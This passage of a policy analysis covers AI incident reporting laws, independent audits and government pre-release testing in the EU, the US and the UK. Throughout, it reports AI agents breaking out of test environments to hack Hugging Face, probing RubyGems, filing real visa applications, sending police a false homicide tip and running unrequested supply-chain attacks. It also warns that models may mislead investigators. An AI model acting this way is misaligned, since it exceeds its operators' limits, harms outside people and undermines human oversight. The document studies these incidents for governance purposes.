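A Commission official took a broader view in remarks that Euronews reported and Hardwareluxx relayed, saying the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. This reading fits the apparent purpose of the exemption. A lab can reasonably experiment without paperwork while the danger stays inside its own systems, but that justification no longer holds once the model is inside someone else's. However, under the text, the exemption depends on whether the model has reached the market, not on where its actions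 have effects. It would also be hard to call the escape a test in real-world conditions, since the phrase more naturally describes a trial that a developer has planned.

Arnold and Llerena identify the two models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have a weaker claim to the exemption for it, because it could hardly call it a model in development. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The obvious worry would be a breakout that involves only an unreleased model, which labs are likely to test before they know all that it can do.

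OpenAI notified the AI Office. Commission officials said on 31 July that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them of their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, so neither company was responding to an immediate threat of a fine. But the notifications don't settle whether the law required them, because a careful company may report an event when its lawyers are unsure whether it has to.

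### What OpenAI did not report

OpenAI treated other incidents differently. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

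OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit flaws. If so, it had nothing serious to report, but if the researchers are right, the case looks like the early stage of another incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI also did not report that its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised message board.

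Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly and reporting only the gravest event known so far. The inference is plausible, though three incidents are too few to show that this is OpenAI's policy. OpenAI announced a new internal system for reporting incidents faster in the same week as Euractiv's article.

In October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Commission's AI Office had requested information about security, outside evaluation and how labs monitor the use of their models. Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the AI Office had found the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. The Commission can make such a request informally or by formal decision, and Hardwareluxx could not establish which it had chosen. When Hardwareluxx reported on the requests, the Commission had not found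 a breach of the Act or imposed a fine.

### The federal turn in October 2026

The federal government had no comparable rule when Anthropic disclosed a new set of incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. In a separate incident, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

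The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, responded around 9 October by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the damage. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. It demanded that Anthropic be fully open with the public and the organisations affected, and compensate anyone harmed. It also warned that it would not tolerate late reports, according to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*.

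The statement specified no enforcement mechanism and no penalty for ignoring the demand. Labs may comply anyway. If Americans for Responsible Innovation is right that the administration has been holding up model releases without published criteria, a lab planning a release has a strong reason to stay on good terms with the administration. Such pressure can work quickly, but a lab can't look up what it has to report, and nobody outside the government can check that officials treat labs alike.

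A few days later, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a process through which labs would tell the federal government about hacks and similar events. The next day, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that occur while labs train and evaluate advanced AI agents: the National Security Agency (NSA), the standards institute NIST and the cybersecurity agency CISA.

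The agencies' term for such an event is "super intelligence control incident". It covers cases in which an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines the limits its operator placed on the task or the means of keeping humans in charge. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, by contrast, the target is a computer system or its data.

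The Hugging Face breach was probably both a control incident at OpenAI, because the agents escaped the test environment, and a cybersecurity incident at Hugging Face, because they entered its systems. The visa applications involved no hacking, but they would probably count as a control incident because the model left a practice environment and acted on a real one. Neither event fits the state definitions well.

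The agencies do not count cases in which an adversary directs the agent as control incidents. If an agent deletes a customer's files because it obeyed an instruction that somebody hid in a web page, the main cause is an attack. If it deletes the same files because it decided that they were in the way of its task, that is a control incident. The distinction matters because the first case calls for better protection against malicious text and the second for a change to the agent or its permissions.

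A control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies set up channels through which labs can report both. They also ask labs to preserve evidence, keep tamper-evident logs, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before turning a system back on. This is the broadest of the American texts, but it is not legally binding.

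### When the clock starts

The false police tip shows why a short reporting deadline may achieve little. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the Philadelphia police learned of it in early October. Hoefer reports that the police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident. Most of that delay came before Anthropic detected the tip.

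If an incident occurred on 1 July and the lab detected it on 25 September, the 72-hour rule that New York and Illinois legislators chose would require a report by 28 September, 89 days after the incident. California's 15-day rule would require one by 10 October, 101 days after. The stricter deadline would bring the report forward by 12 days, far less than the 86 days the lab took to detect the incident.

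News of the visa applications took even longer to reach the government. Anthropic found them in late September and told the State Department in early October, so the one from May had gone unnoticed for about four months. The information wasn't urgent because the applications were incomplete. A false homicide tip is more dangerous, since officers might have gone to somebody's house expecting to find a killer. No reporting deadline, including the 24-hour one for imminent danger, helps if the lab doesn't know that its model has contacted the police.

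Illinois's reporting deadline starts running when a developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A lab with strong evidence therefore can't wait for certainty before reporting, but this rule doesn't make it look for evidence. Anthropic found the intrusions into three organisations by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs after the news about Hugging Face. A lab that had skipped the review would have had less to report and no reporting deadline.

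A duty to detect incidents would close this gap, but legislators would have to decide how much monitoring is enough. Checking every action of every agent could be very expensive, and checking only those that trigger an alarm would miss mistakes that look routine, such as filling in the wrong form.

### Agreement on the duty without agreement on the incident

Illinois passed its reporting duty as part of a bill that cleared the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, said its provisions "closely mirror" existing law in New York and California, according to the television station WAND. The votes are weak evidence about what made the reporting duty acceptable, because they covered the whole bill and don't explain why legislators supported it.

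Older evidence also suggests that incident reporting causes little conflict. In 2024, SB 1047 included a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, and in his veto message Newsom objected to which models and uses the bill covered. By 2025, leading labs had agreed to share information about threats and flaws with each other, though not with a regulator that could fine them.

The evidence of ambiguity is stronger. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* found no consensus on what an AI incident is. That October, before New York and Illinois had enacted their laws, DLA Piper complained that the EU's definition contained undefined terms. Matias and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that there were still no standards for AI incidents.

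On this evidence, incident reporting looks like an experimental measure in Matland's scheme, with high ambiguity and low conflict, though this classification is a judgement, as it is for the other cases. The scheme predicts that such measures will be adopted quickly and practised unevenly. The EU's reporting duty and the laws of three states all came within two years of SB 1047's veto, which is fast for legislation. OpenAI chose to report one incident but not two others, which is consistent with uneven practice, although this is only one company's record.

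The state laws fit Matland's model less well. Most of California's definition is clear, and two compliance officers would agree that it doesn't cover the Hugging Face breach unless the deception clause does. Matland's two variables leave out how much a measure covers, and a precise definition can still exclude nearly every incident. Labs have little reason to fight a duty that applies only after death, injury or a catastrophe, so the high threshold may explain the easy agreement better than vague wording does.

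Ambiguity is the better explanation in the EU, because lawyers and officials read the same text differently and a company had to guess which reading applied. One could distinguish the two explanations by watching how labs respond if a state proposes to include near misses in reporting. If labs object, their earlier agreement depended on the reporting threshold.

### Seven proposals

GovAI's brief, by Zaheed Kara, argues that the public has learned of recent incidents mainly through independent researchers and voluntary disclosures, which suggests that the official channels are missing things. It makes seven recommendations:

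1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses. The false police tip is a candidate if it led to no harm.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. In the EU, this would remove the doubt over tests before release.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. GovAI found that the voluntary investigations of recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, produced useful lessons but left important questions open because of their limited scope.
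4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve, so that an investigator can reconstruct what an agent did.
6. Try out safe harbours, which give legal protection to labs that report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry. The EU's rules do not require labs to share lessons routinely.

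The first recommendation is the most useful and the hardest to write into law. Suppose an agent in a test tries to connect to an outside server and a firewall blocks it. One compliance officer might report a near miss because only one barrier stood between the agent and the internet. Another might decide that the firewall worked and there is nothing to report. A lab that runs thousands of tests a day could honestly file hundreds of reports or none. The federal definition refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risk, which doesn't resolve the disagreement. Regulators could start with a short list of events, such as any unauthorised connection to an outside system, and lengthen it as reports come in.

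Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't see what other people do with the model, so it can't report what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang see this as a gap that better definitions would not close, and they want reporting duties along the whole chain, from the developer to the companies that deploy agents. They also warn that models trained by trial and error may learn to mislead the people investigating them, and that there is no reliable remedy yet. If so, an incident report that relies on a model's own account of its actions would be poor evidence.

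California's main remaining need is better information about serious incidents. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that one of the state's remaining tasks was to ensure that the government receives enough information about them.

### Legal exposure and safe harbour

A good incident report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A lab's lawyers therefore have reason to make the report brief and vague, or to decide that the event didn't meet the definition of an incident, which is easier when the definition is unclear. Matias and Zhang make the related complaint that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

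Illinois only partly protects labs that report incidents. Its act exempts the reports from public records requests, so journalists and rivals can't get them that way. But the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act, receives every report, so a lab that writes candidly about its mistakes is informing its most likely opponent in court. The state may also forward reports to the federal government.

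IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes a safe harbour under which a company would not face liability arising from its participation in the reporting system. The proposal deserves a trial, though its value depends on how far the protection extends. If it covered the incident itself, a lab that injured somebody could escape liability by reporting promptly. A narrower version would keep the report out of court but let the victim sue on other evidence. It could also exclude labs that report late or leave out facts they knew. Labs would gain less from this version, and some might still choose not to report.

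IAPS also suggests a financial incentive for voluntary schemes. Each developer would pay a deposit before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. A lab would then risk losing money if it withheld a report, even where no law requires one. Someone would still have to judge whether the lab was acting in good faith, which is difficult when only the lab knows what it left out.

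## Independent audits of AI developers

Labs write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, so the public must take much of what they say on trust. An outside audit is the obvious remedy. Legislators have put audit clauses into frontier AI bills since 2024 but have removed most of them. Illinois was the first state to enact one. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the clause a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

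### What an outsider can check

An outsider can test a model, audit whether a lab follows its own framework, or audit the lab against an outside standard. Suppose a lab promises in its framework that two outside teams will each spend a week attacking a model's biological safeguards before release. A tester would attack the safeguards. A compliance auditor would ask for the contracts and timesheets, and would report a deviation if the second team had stopped after three days. An auditor using an outside standard could object that a week is too short, even if both teams had worked the full week.

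Illinois requires a compliance audit, and in June 2026 OpenAI proposed much the same requirement for the whole country. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, objects that such an audit doesn't test whether the lab's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. A compliance audit would still help fill the verification gap that critics found in California's law.

Two federal proposals go further. The draft Great American AI Act would require large developers to hire a licensed organisation twice a year to check compliance and judge whether the framework was adequate, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 would have an evaluator examine the models, read the lab's unredacted risk report and publish a review stating where it disagrees.

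In 2025 California considered a clause requiring a compliance audit, while the EU Code of Practice calls for third-party tests of the model. CSIS tracks both as a single measure, "third-party evaluations", across the state bills and the Code. Because the two requirements differ, the survival of the European clause doesn't show that Europeans accepted what Californians had rejected.

### Access, competence, independence and a standard

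An auditor needs all four of these, and the Illinois act deals with some of them better than others.

Access to internal records matters more in auditing an AI lab than in many older kinds of audit. In the 1980s, an audit of American Airlines' booking software found that it put the company's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. That bias was visible in the search results, but nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whether its developer held the safety meeting that its framework requires. According to the law firm Akerman, the Illinois act gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. A lab and its auditor might still disagree about what is necessary, for example if the lab thinks the minutes of a release decision are enough but the auditor wants the staff messages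 that preceded it.

The act requires auditors to have demonstrated skill in frontier AI safety, but no licence certifies that skill. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, pointed to a growing market that includes large international accounting firms. Accountants know how to check that a company follows its own procedures, but few could judge whether a test for biological weapons risks had revealed everything a model can do. Many of the people who could judge this have worked for the labs.

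It is difficult to make auditors independent of the labs they audit. Illinois forbids a lab to hire an auditor with whom it shares a financial interest, but the lab still chooses and pays its auditor. Akerman estimates that the Illinois act covers perhaps a dozen companies, so an audit firm that lost one of them over a harsh report would lose a good part of its market. Under Anthropic's proposal, the government would pay evaluators directly or arrange a common fund. Khan suggests that the government could do the assessments itself, since there are only about five frontier labs, and that this might be faster and more independent.

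The standard is the least settled of the four. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards can help an auditor gather and record evidence. But the auditor's main job is to report whether a lab "substantially complied" with the act, and the standards don't define how large a departure from a safety framework is material, or how many departures a lab can make and still substantially comply.

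### The clause in and out of the texts

| Text | Date | What happened to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | September 2024 | Governor vetoed the bill, which required outside audits |
| California SB 53 | July to September 2025 | Legislators added an annual audit, then removed it |
| EU Code of Practice | 2025 | Final text kept outside evaluation of models, with two exceptions |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Early version had the clause; signed text did not |
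| Great American AI Act | June 2026 | Discussion draft proposes verification twice a year |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Pending in June 2026 | Bill requires outside scrutiny |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Governor signed it, with annual audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | September 2026 | Governor signed rules for auditors, with no duty on labs to hire one |

New York's audit clause met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition". Under California's version, an auditor would have reported each year on whether a large developer complied with its own safety protocol, and the attorney general would have received the results. Both states settled for requiring developers to disclose any outside evaluation, and the Massachusetts bill would do the same.

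Audit clauses were also removed from two California bills outside frontier AI, one on companion chatbots and one on bias in health care. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite numerous attempts. The objection was therefore probably to audits themselves, not only to the rest of SB 53.

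The EU's AI Act requires labs to evaluate their most powerful models but lets them do so internally. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to use outside evaluators as well, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the lab can't find adequate experts. Companies complained that this requirement, even with its exceptions, went beyond the Act. The second exception is sensible while there are few evaluators, but it gives labs an incentive not to search hard for them.

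Illinois has the firmest rule. A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets the size test, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The auditor's report must describe material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, explain the method, name the people who did the work, and disclose any conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. A developer that fails to hire an auditor can face the same fines as one that hides an incident.

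CSIS wrote in June 2026 that Michigan's bill might lose its audit clause, as California's did, because the bill was still far from final approval.

### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" and calls the framework voluntary. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers do not have to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit to operate in California.

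SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 1 January 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization". An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. An auditor may charge the lab market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organisations that misstate their findings, hide conflicts of interest or let their cybersecurity lapse.

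An early version of the bill was much stronger, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private bodies would have certified AI models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless an injured person proved otherwise. This would have given labs a good reason to seek certification, but it would also have given certifiers who wanted customers a reason to be lenient. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

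By June 2026 the plan had become a seven-member state commission that would write two sets of standards, one for minimum compliance and one for labs that wanted to show they did better. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to judge AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. It also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking procedure. Legislators responded to these reasonable concerns by dropping the commission. Under the law, working groups now identify standards and auditors bring their own methods, but no state body is responsible for writing the standard.

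AB 1405 regulates who may sell AI audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or carry out audits covered by the law. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the registry. State-licensed accountants are exempt from some of the rules.

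Legislators postponed the registry from 2027 to 2029 and loosened one of its independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final digest bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only "while participating in the audit". It also includes a general ban on interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An auditor could perhaps take a job at the lab days after signing the report. The 12-month rule would have clearly prohibited this, but it is uncertain whether the general ban would.

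Illinois labs must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, a year before California has to have its auditor registry in place. The first Illinois audits may therefore be finished before California has registered any auditors.

### Voluntary evaluators and the White House Accord

Labs have also promised outside scrutiny that no law requires. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to a report by the news agency ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). An evaluator working inside a lab could observe the debate over a release as it happens, while an annual auditor would have to reconstruct it from documents months later. But embedded evaluators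 may come to share the views of the staff they work beside.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The signatures of Google, Meta and xAI matter most, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for audits. A company that never hires an auditor risks embarrassment and the president's displeasure, but not a fine, because the accord is voluntary.

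Both pledges and the accord are formal adoption, but none of them is evidence that an evaluator or auditor has begun work. Better evidence would be a named organisation, a contract that allows it to publish its findings, or a first review. Such a contract could follow Anthropic's June proposal, under which evaluators could not copy or disclose trade secrets but would otherwise be free to publish, including complaints about how the lab had treated them. If the embedded evaluators get those terms, the public will learn more from them than from a compliance audit, but if they report only to the lab's management, outsiders will again have to trust the lab.

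### The dispute over audits

Yoshua Bengio argues for outside evaluation because companies should not "grade their own homework". A lab losing ground to a rival has a strong reason to find its own safeguards adequate, and even honest people under that pressure may interpret a doubtful test result generously. OpenAI may have been right to judge its safeguards for Astra sufficient, but no one outside the company had a say in that decision.

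Industry groups object to cost, to the loss of confidentiality and to the lack of standards.

Cost is the weakest of these objections against the Illinois act, which applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A $5 million audit would take less than 1% of a covered company's revenue. The objection is stronger against a law with a lower revenue threshold. Khan compares audit and evaluation duties to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier. Running a system of auditors also costs the state money. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for the registry in the July 2025 version of that bill.

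Audits pose a real but manageable risk to confidentiality. Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, warned Illinois legislators that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors. Each extra person with access to a lab's secrets is someone a spy could bribe or hack. But auditors can read documents on the lab's premises and leave without copies, and they seldom need to take away a model's weights to check compliance with a framework.

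The complaint about standards is harder to answer. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) told Illinois that the state was requiring a process without the "infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators" to carry it out. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, predicted that auditors would make highly subjective judgements. Akerman, otherwise fairly favourable to the act, agrees that the market is immature and that no widely recognised certification exists. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same lab and both claim to have followed best practice.

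CCIA wanted Illinois to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had. Virginia's governor had approved a bill on verification organisations on 8 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). Studying first avoids forcing companies to buy bad audits, but it gives audit firms little reason to train people, because no client has to hire them. Anthropic made a similar point in March 2024, when it said that building a prototype and collecting evidence was the way to learn what standards would work. Illinois has chosen a fixed date, which gives firms a reason to invest and about a year and a half to prepare, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes. If no standard exists by then, the first auditors will in effect set one for their own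 clients.

Some of the groups that complain about missing standards have also opposed attempts to supply them. CCIA, TechNet, TechCA and the California Chamber of Commerce jointly opposed AB 1405 when it would have enrolled auditors and set rules for their conduct. In their letter, they argued that auditors should be certified, accountable professionals and that the existing market was "virtually non-existent". The Business Software Alliance's *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter dated 14 August, also opposed the bill. The groups could fairly answer that listing auditors on a state website does not create a professional standard. Even so, they might still oppose a clearer system of audits.

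### Who changed position

Anthropic's position changed most visibly. It had favoured outside testing all along, but came to want the law to act sooner and more firmly. In March 2024, it expected the law to eventually require some third-party testing, but said it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today". On 10 June 2026, it called for models above a compute threshold to undergo mandatory testing by qualified third parties. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that the risks he had once discussed in the abstract were now "clearly here".

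OpenAI's change of position is harder to date. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, but that bill contained so many other duties that its opposition is weak evidence of its view on audits. On 2 June 2026 it asked Congress to require annual audits. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both backed the Illinois bill, and Akerman writes that they supported it throughout the legislative process.

According to LegiScan, the Illinois House passed the bill on 27 May 2026, six days before OpenAI published its federal proposal and two weeks before Anthropic published its own. Both companies already expected an audit in Illinois when they asked for one nationally, so a similar federal duty would have added little to their obligations. Their support for the Illinois bill before the vote is better evidence than their federal proposals that they had accepted the idea of audits.

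The trade associations did not change their position. Chamber of Progress sent its letter on the morning of the House vote. Newsom's signing of the two bills in September 2026 does not show that he had come to favour mandatory audits, because neither bill required one.

### Clearer duty, or later date

Audit requirements were highly ambiguous in 2025 and remained so in 2026. The Illinois act clearly requires a lab to hire an auditor, but compliance officers could easily disagree about which auditors are competent, which materials are reasonably necessary and what substantial compliance means. Each answer would change what the lab has to do. California's abandoned clause left the same gaps. The Illinois act gives more detail about what the auditor's report must contain, which helps a little, but it lists headings without specifying what the auditor should write under them.

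Conflict over audits fell, but only among some of the companies concerned. In 2025 the evidence of conflict was strong. Clauses were removed in two states, and there was a heated argument in Europe. Before the Illinois vote, two leading labs supported the audit and several trade groups opposed it. This evidence suggests that audits were a symbolic measure in Matland's scheme in 2025 and had moved some way towards the experimental type by mid-2026. This is a judgement, and someone who gave the trade groups more weight would still class audits as symbolic.

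Adoption by one state out of three fits the prediction that a symbolic measure would be adopted patchily. This is weak support, because nobody had identified the strong coalitions before the votes.

The duty hardly became clearer, so clarity can't explain why the labs dropped their opposition. Delay alone doesn't seem to explain it either. A company can support an audit requirement in 2026 that will cost it nothing until 2028, and by then Congress may have replaced the state law. But Illinois gave labs about 18 months, whereas the version of SB 53 with an audit clause would have started audits in 2030, more than four years after the act was signed. If a distant date were enough to win agreement, California's clause should have passed more easily.

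The larger difference between the two states is that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. It is unclear whether either company opposed the audit clause in California, because CSIS attributes the removals to industry opposition, which could mean the labs, their trade associations or both. If the two labs opposed the clause in 2025, their change of position probably decided the outcome in Illinois, whether or not recent incidents caused it. If they were neutral, Illinois legislators may have been more willing to overrule the trade associations.

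Postponement may still have mattered in a more limited way, by letting everyone agree before anyone had to define what counts as passing an audit. This can be tested in 2027, when auditors and labs will have to negotiate the first contracts. If the labs that supported the act then dispute access or the meaning of substantial compliance, the 2026 agreement will have depended on leaving those questions open. Opponents may also challenge the act in court, though Akerman expects no serious ruling before mid-2027. It thinks a claim that the act is too vague would probably fail, but considers the argument respectable.

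Congress could also override Illinois's audit requirement before any audits begin. Khan warns that overriding state laws is quick, while writing evaluation methods and certifying assessors takes years. If Congress overrode state laws first, Illinois would lose its audit requirement before a federal one was ready to replace it.

The first reports will show how closely the audits examine what labs do in practice. Illinois auditors must assess whether a lab has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. Edelman's work on civil rights law suggests that companies will create new compliance offices, which an auditor could easily find and praise without establishing that they have any authority. A report that the office objected to a release and that management went ahead anyway would give the public information it could not get from the framework.

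## Government testing before a model is released

Government testers work on the model itself, whereas an auditor can check whether a lab kept its promises without using its model. The testers get access before customers do, try to make the model do dangerous things, and tell the lab what they find. Labs in Britain and the United States take part by agreement, because no law in either country requires them to.

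### How a test works

The lab and the institute first agree on terms. CAISI's agreements cover evaluating models before release, assessing them afterwards and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. They also allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can presumably use secret knowledge of real weapons and attacks. Experts from other agencies may take part.

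Labs frequently give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals don't hide what it can do.

A 2026 British test gives an idea of what evaluators look for. The AI Security Institute examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The company's cyber classifiers, which detect and block requests for hacking help, were switched off, and the model worked in a full simulation so that it could not harm a real system. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a supply-chain attack in nearly three runs out of ten, tampering with software that other people rely on in order to reach their computers. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets lay outside its task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in about one run in sixteen.

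One of OpenAI's own tests had found the opposite, with GPT-5.6 Sol often attacking the surrounding security systems and Astra never doing so. The tests differed, so both results can be right, but anyone who had seen only OpenAI's would have thought Astra was better behaved, which is a good reason to let a second group test the models. The British figures are still a poor guide to what customers will see, because the released model has its classifiers on.

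The lab gets the findings and can fix the model before release, but fixes are optional. NIST calls them "voluntary product improvements". The public learns much less than the lab. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. The British results on Astra came out on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began releasing the model.

### From two labs to five

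Britain set up its institute in 2023, around the time of its AI summit. The Biden administration created an American counterpart on the same pattern, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. Its successor, CAISI, later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

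The first two labs agreed to testing quickly, but the next three, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, did not join until 5 May 2026, more than 20 months later. Meta and Amazon, which also publish safety frameworks, were not in the announcement.

A lab that dislikes a voluntary agreement can decline to sign it, so it has no reason to complain in public. Some labs may have been reluctant during the long gap without saying so publicly.

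### Both institutes drop the word "safety"

In 2025, both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS sees the same move away from the word in the international summits, which became the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in India.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The American center, CAISI, has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

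The British and American testing bodies took on a narrower purpose when they were renamed in 2025. The British government said its institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and the American tests concentrate on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. People who use "safety" to mean protection from discrimination lost a possible ally, and so lost more than people who use it to mean preventing catastrophes. The British test of Astra looked for damage that nobody had requested, which safety researchers have long worried about. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks made in partnership with the American center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

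There is little sign that the new names reduced conflict with the labs. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed under the old name, and the other three signed about a year after the change. A likelier reason those three signed is that Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos Preview a month earlier. The renaming may have mattered more inside the government, since it let an administration that had revoked Biden's AI order keep a testing programme begun under him.

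### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only a handful of partners. The model's hacking ability prompted the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of a possible executive order under which models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe".

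An executive order on AI was ready by late May. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House withdrew it at the last minute, after technology executives had gathered for the signing. President Trump signed a new version on 2 June. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls it nearly identical to the first.

The May draft gave the government access to a model up to 90 days before other trusted partners, and the signed order cut this to up to 30 days, a change that mattered a good deal to labs. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). BGR lists only one other notable difference between the draft and the order, an added role for the Secretary of Commerce, so the White House had probably given up on compulsory review before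 the May ceremony.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A lab may ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who get access next.

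This threshold depends only on how well a model can hack, whereas the thresholds in the state laws depend on how much computation was used to train it. A model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the lab.

The section on testing also says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. The order did not prevent this because its disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, so officials could still restrict a model under a different power.

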